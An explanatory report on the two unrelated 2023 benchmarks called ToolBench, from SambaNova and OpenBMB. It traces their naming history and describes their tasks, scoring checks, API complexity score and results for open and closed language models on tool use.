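# The two 2023 benchmarks called ToolBench

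## Which benchmarks were called ToolBench, and who made them?

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2023, both called ToolBench, measure how well language models operate other software. SambaNova Systems, a company that sells AI hardware and cloud services, published one in May. OpenBMB, an open-source community with close ties to Tsinghua University in Beijing, released the other in July, and the paper *ToolLLM* followed within days. OpenBMB had already used the name in late May for a smaller dataset, which the July one replaced.

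Both groups call their own work "ToolBench", so this report uses distinct names. SambaNova ToolBench is the May benchmark. RapidAPI ToolBench is OpenBMB's July dataset, named after the online marketplace that supplied its material. The BMTools release is OpenBMB's late May dataset, named after the toolkit it was built on.

### API calls, tools and benchmarks

A language model only produces text, so it can't check today's weather or send an email on its own. But it can write a line that another program can process. An API (application programming interface) is a function or web address through which one program sends requests to another, and each request is an API call.

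OpenBMB's documentation, a copy of which is on the software index Ecosyste.ms, includes the sample request "What is the weather in New York today?" A model with access to a weather service first writes something like `get_weather(city="New York", day="today")`. The program running the model extracts that line, sends it to the weather service, and adds the response (say, 18 degrees and rain) to the model's prompt. The model can then answer the user or make another call. This is called tool use, tool manipulation, or tool learning. The weather service is the tool, and one tool may offer several APIs, such as one for current conditions and another for the forecast.

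SambaNova's September 2023 blog post, *Enabling Open Source LLMs to Become Effective Tool Manipulators*, uses the example of a calculator to explain why a language model might be taught to use tools. Language models are often worse at mathematics than at writing, and teaching a model to use a calculator takes less effort than training it on problems at every level of difficulty. The model must still call the tool correctly. It can pick the wrong function, fill in the wrong value for a city, or write a line of code that will not run, and SambaNova found open-source models prone to all three errors.

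A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A training dataset is a collection of worked examples from which a model learns. A developer can hold back part of a dataset to use as a test, as OpenBMB did with RapidAPI ToolBench. But most of RapidAPI ToolBench consists of training examples, and *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduces it as "an instruction-tuning dataset for tool use". Instruction tuning is fine-tuning, or further training, on requests paired with good responses. SambaNova ToolBench, which has eight tasks, fits the name better because SambaNova built it to check whether its own methods for improving open models worked.

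### The order of events

The earliest trace of the name ToolBench is in SambaNova's *starcoder-toolbench* (2023), a version of the code-writing model StarCoder. Its first commit (a saved change) on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, is dated 24 May 2023, though this does not prove that the page was public that day. On 25 May, Xu and colleagues at SambaNova submitted *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (2023), whose abstract describes the benchmark and calls it ToolBench.

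On the same day, 25 May, OpenBMB announced more than 100,000 training examples of tool use in the news log of its toolkit BMTools, also preserved by Ecosyste.ms. They were labelled only "data-sft", for supervised fine-tuning. In the log's entry for 28 May, OpenBMB announced the release of ToolBench, "a large-scale tool learning benchmark together with a capable model". The GitHub repository OpenBMB/ToolBench dates from that morning, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*.

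On 27 July, OpenBMB added a new version, RapidAPI ToolBench, to the same repository. It had 16,464 APIs, compared with a handful of tools in the May dataset. The ToolLLM paper came out around the end of July; OpenBMB dated it 1 August in its log. The conference version, by Qin, Liang and colleagues (2024), was a spotlight paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences.

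The July data went into the old repository, so a link to OpenBMB/ToolBench in a text from June 2023 now leads to a different dataset from the one the writer saw. The May files are still on a side branch named "legacy". An article by Xinzhiyuan (2023), a Chinese technology outlet, went up on Tencent Cloud on 5 August, nine days after the replacement. It still describes the May release and repeats the warning that the data was not yet final.

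No evidence has turned up that either group took the name from the other. SambaNova cannot have got it from OpenBMB's public release, which came three days after SambaNova's paper. OpenBMB could have taken it from SambaNova, since its data did not have the name on 25 May and had it on 28 May. But that timing is a weak reason to think it did, because "ToolBench" is an obvious name for a benchmark for tools, and a third group already had one called APIBench.

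OpenBMB's researchers certainly knew of the other ToolBench by the autumn. A table in Qin and colleagues' paper compares their dataset with earlier ones, and two of its columns are headed "ToolBench", one marked "this work" and the other credited to Xu and colleagues. The table gives 126,486 examples for RapidAPI ToolBench, a size the data reached only with an update at the end of August. This version of the paper is therefore later than that update, and it doesn't show whether they knew of the other benchmark in May.

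Neither group renamed its benchmark afterwards. SambaNova was still using the name in the September blog post, six weeks after RapidAPI ToolBench came out, and again in a workshop version of its paper, *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*. GitHub has both sambanova/toolbench and OpenBMB/ToolBench. On Hugging Face, the account ToolBench holds OpenBMB's models, while the page "toolbench-leaderboard" holds SambaNova's scores. The shared name has led to mix-ups. Steel.dev's *Tool use benchmark* page, for example, credits OpenBMB's benchmark with 2,746 tasks, the number of examples that Qin and colleagues list for SambaNova's.

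The two groups also had much the same goal, so a reader who skims the abstracts could easily think both papers describe one benchmark. Both groups had observed that open models, which anyone can download and run, were worse at using tools than closed ones such as GPT-4, and both set out to close the gap. SambaNova had business customers in mind, who may not want to send sensitive data to an outside provider. Qin and colleagues wrote about wider access to the technology and about closed models whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.

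### The BMTools release

OpenBMB's May dataset is the least known of the three and the easiest to overlook, because its successor took over its name and address. It grew out of BMTools, a toolkit OpenBMB started on GitHub at the end of March 2023. With BMTools, a developer writes an ordinary Python function and registers it as a tool, and a language model can then read its description and call it. OpenBMB wanted to build an open, academic counterpart to the plugins OpenAI had added to ChatGPT.

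In May, the README, or front page, of OpenBMB's *ToolBench* listed nine single tools: weather, chemistry, translation, maps, stock prices, meta-analysis, Bing search, the calculation engine Wolfram, and a database. It also listed three scenarios in which a model has to combine several tools: planning a holiday with Google Places, Wikipedia, weather and web search; looking up films; and gathering scientific material and turning it into files and slides.

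OpenBMB had OpenAI's models generate all the data and then filtered it. The README lists 98,798 requests for the single tools (31,089 of them for Bing search) and 1,317 for the combined scenarios. The total of just over 100,000 matches the "data-sft" announcement of 25 May, so this is probably the same data under a new name. Most of it was not in the download, which had 1,000 examples for each single tool and all the examples for the combined scenarios. Combined requests average 14 to 18 steps, compared with 2 to 6 for single-tool requests.

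Each step in an example records the model's thought, the call it makes, and the response. The sample OpenBMB chose for the README, which uses a translation tool, shows this format and also how rough the data could be. A user asks for an Arabic sentence about the branches of the armed forces to be translated into Arabic. The model calls `get_translation` with an English version of the sentence, "What are the three branches of the military?", and Arabic as the target language. The tool returns an Arabic sentence that means much the same as the original. The call is well formed, but the translation is pointless because the user's sentence was already in Arabic.

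The sample with several tools has a similar flaw. A user asks for case studies of successful renewable energy projects in Africa, with costs and environmental impact. The search returns only general information. The model's output acknowledges this, but its next planned step is still to make a slide presentation.

For automatic scoring, OpenBMB drew 100 steps at random for each tool. On average, 73 were intermediate calls and 27 were final answers. A call got credit only if it exactly matched the stored example. OpenBMB scored the final answers with Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, relative to their length. Both methods compare the model's text with a stored text, without running the call to see whether it works. In the translation example, a model that wrote "armed forces" where the stored call has "military" would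 be scored as right on the function but wrong on the input, even though its call would work equally well.

A fine-tuned LLaMA 7B (the small version of Meta's open model) chose the stored function in 77% of cases and matched the stored input in 53%, compared with 64% and 40% for OpenBMB's own model, CPM-Bee, at the same setting. CPM-Bee scored higher on final answers, with a Rouge-L score of 0.55 against 0.27 for LLaMA.

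OpenBMB also tried human graders and ChatGPT as a grader. The human graders checked ten requests for each of six tools and passed 90% of the fine-tuned LLaMA's calls and 76.7% of its final answers. ChatGPT gave marks out of ten to answers from OpenBMB's fine-tuned model, ToolLLaMA, and to its own. ToolLLaMA came out ahead on chemistry, maps and stocks, level on translation, and behind on weather and Wolfram. The widest gap was about half a point, on what seem to have been fifteen cases per tool. Xinzhiyuan reported in a headline that ToolLLaMA had surpassed ChatGPT, which overstates these results. It would be fairer to say that ChatGPT rated the two models roughly level. OpenBMB later gave the name ToolLLaMA to a different model, which it trained on RapidAPI ToolBench.

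In May, OpenBMB had not yet published a paper on this work. It promised one soon and in the meantime asked users to cite *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, a broader paper on tool use from April 2023. Yujia Qin is the first author of both that paper and *ToolLLM*, so "Qin et al., 2023" next to the word ToolBench can mean either one. The title shows which paper a writer meant, but the number of tools is a better guide to the dataset, because the three releases differ so much in size.

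| | SambaNova ToolBench | BMTools release | RapidAPI ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | SambaNova Systems | OpenBMB | OpenBMB, with researchers from Tsinghua and other institutions |
| Date | 25 May 2023 | 28 May 2023 | 27 July 2023 |
| Paper | *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* | None of its own; OpenBMB asked for citations of *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* | *ToolLLM*, by Qin and colleagues |
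| GitHub repository | sambanova/toolbench | OpenBMB/ToolBench, now on the "legacy" branch | OpenBMB/ToolBench, main branch |
| Number of tools | 8 | 9 single tools, plus 3 scenarios that combine tools | 3,451, with 16,464 APIs |
| Main purpose | Testing models | Training models, with a small test | Training models, with test sets |

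## What does SambaNova's ToolBench ask a model to do, and how is it scored?

SambaNova ToolBench has eight tasks. In each test case, a model receives a request in plain language, usually with descriptions of the functions it can use, and must write the calls that carry out the request. SambaNova wrote a separate check for most of the tasks. Some checks run the calls on a live service and examine the result, while the one for VirtualHome compares the model's list of actions with stored lists. Because the checks differ, scores on different tasks are not directly comparable.

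### From request to verdict

*On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* includes a Google Sheets case that is small enough to follow all the way through. The prompt contains this table:

| Product | Cost | Price |
|---|---|---|
| beef | 1 | 3 |
| pork | 5 | 4 |
| chicken | 10 | 11 |

The request is "Update beef's price to 10." The expected answer is one line of Python, `worksheet.update("C2", 10)`.

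Before the model writes anything, a search program called a retriever selects documentation for it. The Google Sheets task has 108 functions, and many of the open models SambaNova tested limited the whole prompt to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The retriever therefore passes on just ten function descriptions. SambaNova used BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. If BM25 leaves out the function the model needs, that omission makes the model fail unless it can recall the function from training or copy it from a solved example.

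A second retriever picks demonstration examples, which are solved cases with requests similar in meaning to the new one. SambaNova put three of them in the prompt for most of its tests, and none in the zero-shot setting. The prompt ends with the new request and the word "Action:", after which the model writes its calls. In some tests SambaNova also added instructions to write only code and not to make up functions.

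SambaNova calls a model with access to this documentation an action generator. In simplified notation, the action generator A produces the calls C = A(g, D, O), where g is the goal, D is the retrieved documentation, and O is any other information in the prompt.

A script cuts off anything the model wrote after its answer, runs the code on a real Google sheet, and compares the result with the expected sheet. The case passes only if every cell has the right value and format, which here means 10 in cell C2 and no other changes. The request does not name the cell, so the model has to work out that Price is the third column, C, and that beef is in row 2, below the headings. A call that updates B2 would change beef's cost, and the case would fail. But `worksheet.update_cell(2, 3, 10)`, which gives the row and column as numbers, should pass because it produces the expected sheet. An exact-match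 check like the one in OpenBMB's BMTools release would reject it.

SambaNova turned off random sampling and scored only the model's top output, reasoning that a user who runs a call on real software may be unable to undo it.

This case is single-step, meaning the model writes all its calls, however many, before seeing the result of any. In a multi-step task, the response to each round of calls appears as O in the model's next prompt, and the model keeps writing calls until the task reaches an end state. Xu and colleagues class WebShop and Tabletop as the multi-step tasks.

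### The eight tasks

SambaNova created five of the tasks and adapted VirtualHome, WebShop and Tabletop from existing research. OpenWeather, The Cat API and Google Sheets use real services, and the rest are simulations. The functions are shell commands, Python or text, according to SambaNova.

| Task | Setting | API functions | Demonstration examples | Test cases | API complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
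| OpenWeather | Real weather service | 9 | 18 | 100 | 2.2 |
| The Cat API | Real cat-picture service | 6 | 12 | 100 | 1.4 |
| Home Search | Simulated property search | 15 | 10 | 100 | 7.3 |
| Trip Booking | Simulated travel search | 20 | 11 | 120 | 11.1 |
| Google Sheets | Real spreadsheets | 108 | 10 | 70 | 8.4 |
| VirtualHome | Simulated household | 40 | 83 | 100 | 12.3 |
| WebShop | Simulated online shop | 2 | 1,533 or 200 | 100 | 0.0 |
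| Tabletop | Simulated robot arm | 32 | 74 | 105 | 4.6 |

The columns add up to 232 functions and 795 test cases. The test cases and all the demonstration examples, including both WebShop sets, total 2,746, the number Qin and colleagues list for this benchmark. Most of those are examples for the prompt, not tests.

### Tasks on real services

In OpenWeather, the model writes a request to a public weather service. One sample goal is to get the current weather in Palo Alto, in English and in imperial units. The answer is a line starting with `curl`, a command that sends a web request from the command line. Each of the nine kinds of request requires two or three values, such as longitude and latitude, and can have up to three optional ones, such as the language.

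The script runs the first line that begins with `curl`, so an explanation above that line does not affect the score. If the command returns an error code, the script marks the answer "not executable". Otherwise, it compares the service's response with the response to the stored request, and the two must match exactly.

A request can easily count as executable here because, by default, `curl` reports success whenever a server replies, even with an error message. A request for a misspelt city would probably count as executable but fail the comparison.

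Weather also changes, so an exact match between two reports is a fair test only if the script sends both requests at nearly the same time. Xu and colleagues name public services as one source of randomness in their results, but their scores barely changed across three runs of the main experiments.

The Cat API is an online collection of cat pictures. A model has to search it with filters, vote on pictures, and add, list or delete favourites. SambaNova scores most of these requests as it does in OpenWeather, by running both the model's request and the stored one and comparing the responses. This doesn't work for deletions, because a favourite can be deleted only once and the second request would fail even if it was correct. SambaNova instead requires the text of the model's deletion request to match the stored text exactly. A model that writes the parts of a `curl` command in an unusual but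 valid order can therefore pass on a search and fail on a deletion.

Of the 108 Google Sheets functions, 100 come from gspread, a Python library for editing Google's spreadsheets, and eight handle a sheet's contents as a data table in Python. The 70 test cases cover only common jobs: updating cells, sorting, filtering, formatting, merging cells, adding or deleting rows and columns, and making pivot tables. Many of the functions probably never appear in a correct answer and only make it harder for the retriever to find the right ones.

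Some requests depend on small details of the library. For a request to write the sum of cells B1 to B4 in the cell below them, the sample answer is `worksheet.update('B5', '=SUM(B1:B4)', raw=False)`. The argument `raw=False` makes Google Sheets treat the text as a formula. Without it, the cell would show the formula as plain text, so its value would be wrong.

### Simulated tasks

Home Search imitates the search form on a property website. One function sets the location, one chooses between buying and renting, twelve set criteria such as price or number of bedrooms, and one starts the search. In Home Search, calls are "executable" if they follow that order.

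If the order is right, the script computes an F1 score by comparing the criteria the model set with those in the stored answer. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision (the share of the model's criteria that are correct) and R is recall (the share of the stored answer's criteria that the model set).

The page for *LLaMA-30B-toolbench*, one of the models SambaNova fine-tuned, has a sample request for this task. The request is for a home to rent in Santa Clarita with 3.5 bathrooms, at least two balconies and at least 1,700 square feet, at a price between $110,000 and $1,753,000. The unrealistic rent suggests that SambaNova filled in a template with random numbers, as it did to make training data. Apart from the location and the choice to rent, the request has five criteria, since the minimum and maximum price count separately. A model that omitted the balconies but got the rest right would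 have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

It is less clear whether that answer would pass. Xu and colleagues report a success rate for Home Search, not an average F1, and they do not give the F1 needed for success. A perfect F1 is the most likely requirement, because missing a single criterion is enough to fail the very similar Trip Booking task.

SambaNova also left three of the twelve criterion functions out of all ten demonstration examples, despite its general rule that every function should appear in at least one. A model has to rely on the descriptions of these three functions to use them.

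Trip Booking covers hotels, tickets, or both, and has stricter rules. The model must choose the booking type first, and that choice determines which other calls it has to make. An answer is non-executable if it omits a compulsory call or makes certain calls in the wrong order. An answer that omits only an optional call is executable but unsuccessful.

SambaNova's sample request is to book two adult and four child tickets for a cruise from Stockton to Baltimore on 29 July 2023. A correct program uses ten of the 20 functions. It defines two locations and a date, passes them to the right functions, sets the booking type, the transport and both ticket numbers, and starts the search. A program that omits the departure date is not executable, whereas one that omits the child tickets should run but still fail, because the function for child tickets is not marked as compulsory. Both programs score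 zero, so the distinction is useful only for diagnosing errors.

VirtualHome simulates household activities. The model gets an activity, such as "Read book", and writes the actions for it. SambaNova started with 202 activities from earlier research and removed those with identical solutions, which left 183. It drew 100 at random as test cases and kept the other 83, with their 512 solutions, as demonstrations.

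Here an answer is executable if the script can parse it as a list of valid actions on objects it recognises. The script then compares the list with each stored solution by finding their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both, just as Rouge-L does for words. SambaNova divides the length of that series by the length of the longer list and, if an activity has several solutions, keeps the highest score.

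One solution for "Read book" has five actions: find a novel, grab it, find a chair, sit on it, and read the novel. A model that skipped the two chair actions would score 0.6 against this solution, even though its plan still ends with reading the novel. Of all the tasks, VirtualHome least fits Xu and colleagues' claim that their benchmark evaluates "real execution results".

SambaNova reports two scores for VirtualHome, executability before the slash and LCS after it, and they can differ widely. LLaMA-30B without demonstration examples scored 78.0 for executability and 0.3 for LCS, so most of its answers were valid lists of actions that had almost nothing to do with the activity.

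WebShop is a simulated online shop. The model has two functions, one to search for text and one to click a button. In one example, the shopper wants a 12-by-10-foot, high-resolution backdrop with marine animals for less than $100. The sample answer begins with `search[12x10ft high resolution marine animal backdrop]`. The shop returns a page of results, and the model has to keep clicking buttons until it buys something. SambaNova used a version of the shop with 1,000 random products and allowed 25 steps.

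Xu and colleagues describe the WebShop score in two ways. In the main text, they say they report rewards, which in WebShop run from 0 to 1 depending on how well the purchase fits the request. In the appendix, they define success as a purchase with any positive reward. A backdrop of the right kind but the wrong size could earn partial credit under the first description, and it would then count as a full success under the second.

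WebShop also has two columns in SambaNova's results, because there are two sets of demonstration examples. The Long set has 1,533 complete records of people shopping, many of them too long to fit in a model's prompt. For the Short set, SambaNova removed 80% of the irrelevant products from the page descriptions and kept only the 200 shortest records. Both columns use the same test cases.

In Tabletop, the model writes code for a simulated robot arm that moves up to four coloured blocks and four bowls. To move the green block to the top right corner, the sample answer calls `parse_position('top right corner')` to get the coordinates and then `put_first_on_second` to put the block there. A case succeeds if every object ends up within a small distance of its target. Any code that achieves this counts, much as in Google Sheets. The original Tabletop data has examples but no separate function descriptions,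 so SambaNova tested this task only with demonstration examples in the prompt, and the model has to learn the functions from those.

### The API complexity score

To show how hard each task is, Xu and colleagues calculated an API complexity score. It measures how far the functions in the test cases are from those in the demonstration examples. For each test case t, they find the nearest example e, and they average the distances over all the test cases:

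S = average over t of [ minimum over e of d(t, e) ]

The distance d comes from a thought experiment in which someone turns an example into the answer to a test case by random edits. Each call in the example has a 50% chance of being dropped, so the chance of dropping exactly the right calls and keeping the others is (1/2)ⁿ for an example with n calls. The person then fills each gap by picking one of the task's N functions at random. With m gaps, the chance of picking the right function every time is (1/N)ᵐ. The distance is the logarithm of one over the combined probability:

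d(t, e) = log [ 1 / ( (1/2)ⁿ × (1/N)ᵐ ) ] = n log 2 + m log N

In Xu and colleagues' illustration, a task has ten functions. The example uses functions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the test case needs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Dropping function 3 and keeping the other three has a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. Adding functions 5 and 6 has a probability of (1/10)², or 1 in 100. The combined probability is 1 in 1,600, and its negative natural logarithm gives a distance of about 7.4.

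A missing function adds more to the distance in a task with many functions, which makes sense. But every call in the example also adds log 2, so even a perfect match with eight calls has a distance of 5.5. The high scores for Trip Booking and VirtualHome may therefore partly reflect long programs rather than unfamiliar combinations of functions.

The score doesn't account for the order of the calls or, for most tasks, the values the model has to fill in. In OpenWeather and The Cat API, where each answer is a single call, Xu and colleagues treated every valid web address with its parameters as a separate option. This gave 37 options instead of nine for OpenWeather, and 52 instead of six for The Cat API.

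The score also depends on which examples a model has, not only on the test. When Xu and colleagues replaced the demonstration examples with their training data, the score for Home Search fell from 7.3 to 6.4 on the same test cases.

WebShop has a score of 0.0. Its two functions appear throughout the examples, so a model never faces an unfamiliar combination. Xu and colleagues set the score to 0 "by definition", although the formula can't give zero for an example that contains any calls, because each call adds log 2. The task is still hard because the model has to decide what to type and which button to click. To buy the backdrop, it has to choose good search words, read a page of products, compare sizes and prices, and copy the right button's name.

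Xu and colleagues group such difficulties under "advanced reasoning" and mark three tasks as needing it: Google Sheets, WebShop and Tabletop. Their example from Google Sheets is working out that the price of beef is in cell C2.

Xu and colleagues tested the score on the other five tasks by comparing its ranking of the tasks with the ranking by each model's error rates. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 1.0 for LLaMA-30B and CodeGen, 0.7 for StarCoder and 0.2 for GPT-4. They call the first three results near-perfect, which overstates the 0.7. They attribute GPT-4's low figure to its very high scores on four of the five tasks, where small random differences can change the order. A simpler measure based on F1 did worse for all four models. Five tasks are too few to prove much, but the score seems to be a rough guide to how much trouble the weaker models had choosing functions.

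### Number and variety of test cases

Most tasks have about 100 test cases, so each case is worth about one percentage point. Google Sheets has 70, so each is worth 1.4 points. If a model passes half the cases, the 95% margin of error is about ten points with 100 cases and about twelve with 70. Xu and colleagues' repeated runs do not reduce this uncertainty, because they used the same cases each time. A gap of three or four points between two models on one task could easily result from which requests SambaNova happened to write.

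Many of the cases are also similar to each other. The 105 Tabletop cases consist of 15 types of instruction, each with seven starting layouts, and OpenWeather's 100 requests fall into nine categories. A model that misunderstands one type of request is therefore likely to fail several cases.

Scores on the three tasks that use real services could also drop without any change in the model. If Google or OpenWeather changes its API, an answer that was correct in 2023 may stop working.

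Each task has only one tool, and the prompt never includes functions from another task. A model never has to choose between tools or combine them, for example by looking up a forecast and entering it in a spreadsheet. Google Sheets has the most functions, 108, and the retriever narrows those to ten before the model starts.

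## What did SambaNova find about open-source models, and what does its leaderboard show?

In SambaNova's May 2023 tests, GPT-4 was far ahead of the open models on most of the eight tasks. With extra training and better prompts, three open models matched GPT-4 on OpenWeather and The Cat API and came fairly close on Home Search and Trip Booking, but they stayed far behind on Google Sheets and Tabletop. The averages on SambaNova's public leaderboard don't show this split, because gains on some tasks cancel out losses on others.

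### Three kinds of error

*On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* starts with a result on Home Search. With function descriptions but no demonstration examples, GPT-4 passed 77% of the test cases and StarCoder passed 7%. LLaMA-30B and CodeGen, a code-writing model from Salesforce, failed all of them.

Xu and colleagues sorted the failures on OpenWeather into wrong APIs, wrong arguments, and output that can't run, such as an explanation in place of code.

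| Share of the 100 weather cases | GPT-4 | LLaMA-30B | StarCoder | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong API | 0% | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| Wrong arguments | 14% | 32% | 23% | 63% |
| Non-executable output | 5% | 7% | 23% | 0% |
| All failures | 19% | 61% | 68% | 93% |

The percentages are shares of all test cases. According to the paper's text, wrong arguments cause up to 63% of the failures, but for CodeGen they cause 63 failures out of 93, or 68%. Each failed case counts only once, under the first category that applies: non-executable, wrong API, then wrong arguments. A call to the wrong function with the wrong city therefore counts only as a wrong API, so the table probably understates how often the models filled in wrong values.

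SambaNova also tested whether the models could pick the right weather function without documentation. GPT-4 could, while the open models struggled. Xu and colleagues suggest that closed models may have learned about such APIs in training. That is plausible for OpenWeather, a public service with documentation online. But it doesn't explain GPT-4's lead on Home Search, whose functions SambaNova made up, so GPT-4 must also have been better at using documentation it had never seen.

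To reduce wrong arguments, SambaNova paired each weather request with a hand-picked example that had the same goal but different values. Success rates rose by up to 45 points. Nobody could hand-pick an example for every request in real use, so this is more an upper limit on how much an example can help than a practical fix.

### Three remedies

The first remedy was to fine-tune the open models on generated data, which the paper calls model alignment. A developer writes a template such as "What is the present weather situation in {city}?" and a `curl` command with the same gap. A program then fills the gaps with random values from a list. For OpenWeather, SambaNova wrote 90 templates and filled each one 20 times to get 1,800 training samples. It also made 1,800 for each of The Cat API, Home Search and Trip Booking, using 30 to 100 templates per task.

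For Home Search, SambaNova made sure that no training sample used the same combination of functions as a test case. It couldn't do this for OpenWeather, because each answer is a single call and the training data covers every function. The tuned models had therefore been trained on every type of weather request in the test, though with different values.

The other four tasks had no such templates, and SambaNova took their training samples directly from demonstration examples. That gave 1,800 samples for WebShop, 512 for VirtualHome, 118 for Google Sheets and 74 for Tabletop. Google Sheets and Tabletop together made up only 2% of the 9,704 samples. SambaNova then tuned each of the three models on all the data combined, so one version of each model had to handle all eight tasks.

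The second remedy was the retriever that puts three similar demonstration examples in the prompt. Home Search has only ten examples to choose from, and none uses exactly the functions a test case needs. Even so, the examples alone raised LLaMA-30B from 0.0 to 66.0 and StarCoder from 7.0 to 82.0. In its September blog post, SambaNova reported that accuracy rises sharply as examples are added but soon levels off.

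The third was a system prompt, fixed instructions to write only code and not to make up functions. On OpenWeather, this alone raised StarCoder from 32.0 to 71.0, a larger gain than its 23 non-executable answers can account for. It did not help with the longer programs in Home Search, where LLaMA-30B stayed at zero and StarCoder fell from 7.0 to 2.0.

According to Xu and colleagues, one developer took about a day per tool on average to prepare the data, which involved writing the templates, listing the values and generating the samples. This excludes the tuning, which SambaNova ran on four A100 graphics processors. The average includes three tasks for which earlier research had already supplied most of the examples, so a company with a large tool and no existing examples might need longer.

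### Results with the remedies

SambaNova gave GPT-4 the same system prompt and examples, but OpenAI did not offer tuning for it at the time, so the comparison is between tuned open models and an untuned GPT-4. That is fair for a company deciding which to use, but it is weaker evidence of which model is better in general.

| Task | GPT-4, zero-shot | LLaMA-30B, zero-shot | GPT-4 with prompt and examples | LLaMA-30B with all remedies | Best of the three open models with all remedies |
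|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWeather | 81.3 | 39.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 (LLaMA-30B) |
| The Cat API | 97.4 | 49.0 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 99.0 (CodeGen) |
| Home Search | 76.6 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 (LLaMA-30B) |
| Trip Booking | 91.5 | 0.0 | 99.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 (LLaMA-30B) |
| Google Sheets | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 2.9 | 21.2 (StarCoder) |
| VirtualHome (LCS) | 8.0 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 (LLaMA-30B) |
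| WebShop (Short) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 (CodeGen) |
| Tabletop | not tested | not tested | 83.8 | 7.5 | 16.2 (CodeGen) |

According to the paper's abstract, the remedies boost open models "by up to 90% success rate". These are percentage points, and the largest gain is CodeGen's on OpenWeather, from 7.0 to 97.7. The abstract of the workshop version, *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, gives 94%, which is higher than any gain in the May paper's main results.

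Both abstracts also claim that the open models are competitive with GPT-4 on four of the eight tasks. The four are OpenWeather, The Cat API, VirtualHome and WebShop, and the results support the claim better on some of these tasks than on others.

The open models matched GPT-4 on OpenWeather and The Cat API, the two easiest tasks. Each request needs only one call, and all the models scored above 90. On each task, GPT-4 and the best open model differed by one test case in a hundred.

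On VirtualHome, LLaMA-30B's actions overlapped slightly more with the stored solutions than GPT-4's did (24.3 against 21.7), but only 16% of its answers were executable, compared with 29% of GPT-4's. Both models did badly, and a 2.6-point lead in overlap is weak evidence that either was better at planning household activities.

WebShop shouldn't count as evidence that the tuned models are competitive with GPT-4, because GPT-4 and two of the three tuned models scored 0.0, and the third, CodeGen, scored only 3.5. GPT-4's zero is also suspicious, since the much weaker LLaMA-13B scored 27.6 with three examples and no other remedy. GPT-4 most likely failed because of something in the prompt or the required format.

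That leaves two clear ties out of eight. Home Search and Trip Booking, which the headline omits, are better evidence that the remedies work. Both tasks need several calls in the right order. LLaMA-30B failed every case on both before the remedies and scored 87.0 and 85.8 after them, while GPT-4's lead shrank from 76.6 and 91.5 points to 11.0 and 13.4.

### Which remedy did the work?

To separate the remedies' effects, SambaNova added each one alone to the zero-shot setting, then removed each one from the full set. It counted how many tasks got better or worse.

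| Change | LLaMA-30B | StarCoder | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add system prompt only | 4 better | 4 better | 4 better |
| Add three examples only | 8 better | 8 better | 8 better |
| Add tuning only | 7 better | 7 better | 7 better |
| Remove system prompt from full set | 0 worse | 2 worse | 3 worse |
| Remove examples from full set | 3 worse | 4 worse | 5 worse |
| Remove tuning from full set | 5 worse | 5 worse | 7 worse |

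Xu and colleagues conclude that tuning "does the heavy lifting". The counts alone are weak support for this, since a gain of one point counts the same as a gain of 80. At least one count is also inconsistent with the detailed scores in the paper's appendix. With three examples, CodeGen fell from 78.0 to 72.0 on The Cat API, so it can't have improved on all eight tasks.

On Trip Booking, tuning alone raised LLaMA-30B's score from 0.0 to 87.5, while examples alone raised it to 45.0. On Google Sheets, tuning alone gave 4.3 and examples alone gave 37.1. Tuning helped more where SambaNova had templates that could produce 1,800 varied samples. Where it had only a small set of fixed examples, putting three of them in the prompt worked much better than training on them.

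### How the leaderboard calculates its average

SambaNova's leaderboard on Hugging Face lists a score for each task and an average. Its code shows that the average covers eight columns:

Average = (OpenWeather + The Cat API + Home Search + Trip Booking + Google Sheets + VirtualHome + WebShop Short + Tabletop) / 8

GPT-4's eight scores average (93.0 + 96.0 + 97.0 + 96.7 + 62.9 + 23.5 + 0.0 + 81.0) / 8 = 68.8. The same calculation gives 67.2 for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

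The code leaves out WebShop Long, which makes little difference because no model scores above 5.8 on it. More seriously, the average mixes three kinds of score. Six columns are success rates, the VirtualHome score is the overlap with stored action lists, and the WebShop score is a reward. An average of 68.8 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 completed 68.8% of the test cases.

The WebShop column has a large effect on the ranking. The best open model is the 34B Instruct version of Code Llama, Meta's code-writing model. It averages 64.8, only 4.0 points behind GPT-4. Without WebShop, GPT-4 would average 78.6 and the best open model would be the ordinary 34B Code Llama, at 71.1. The gap would almost double, to 7.4 points, because GPT-4's odd zero on WebShop would no longer lower its average.

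### Why tuning barely changed LLaMA's average

The leaderboard lists the three tuned models separately from their untuned versions. All the scores are for prompts with three demonstration examples.

| Task | LLaMA-30B, untuned | LLaMA-30B, tuned | StarCoder, untuned | StarCoder, tuned | CodeGen, untuned | CodeGen, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWeather | 78.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 99.0 | 63.7 | 97.7 |
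| The Cat API | 84.0 | 94.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 |
| Home Search | 66.0 | 87.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.0 |
| Trip Booking | 45.0 | 85.8 | 51.7 | 80.8 | 28.3 | 77.5 |
| Google Sheets | 37.1 | 2.9 | 48.0 | 21.2 | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| VirtualHome (LCS) | 21.7 | 24.3 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 15.7 | 17.2 |
| WebShop (Short) | 30.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
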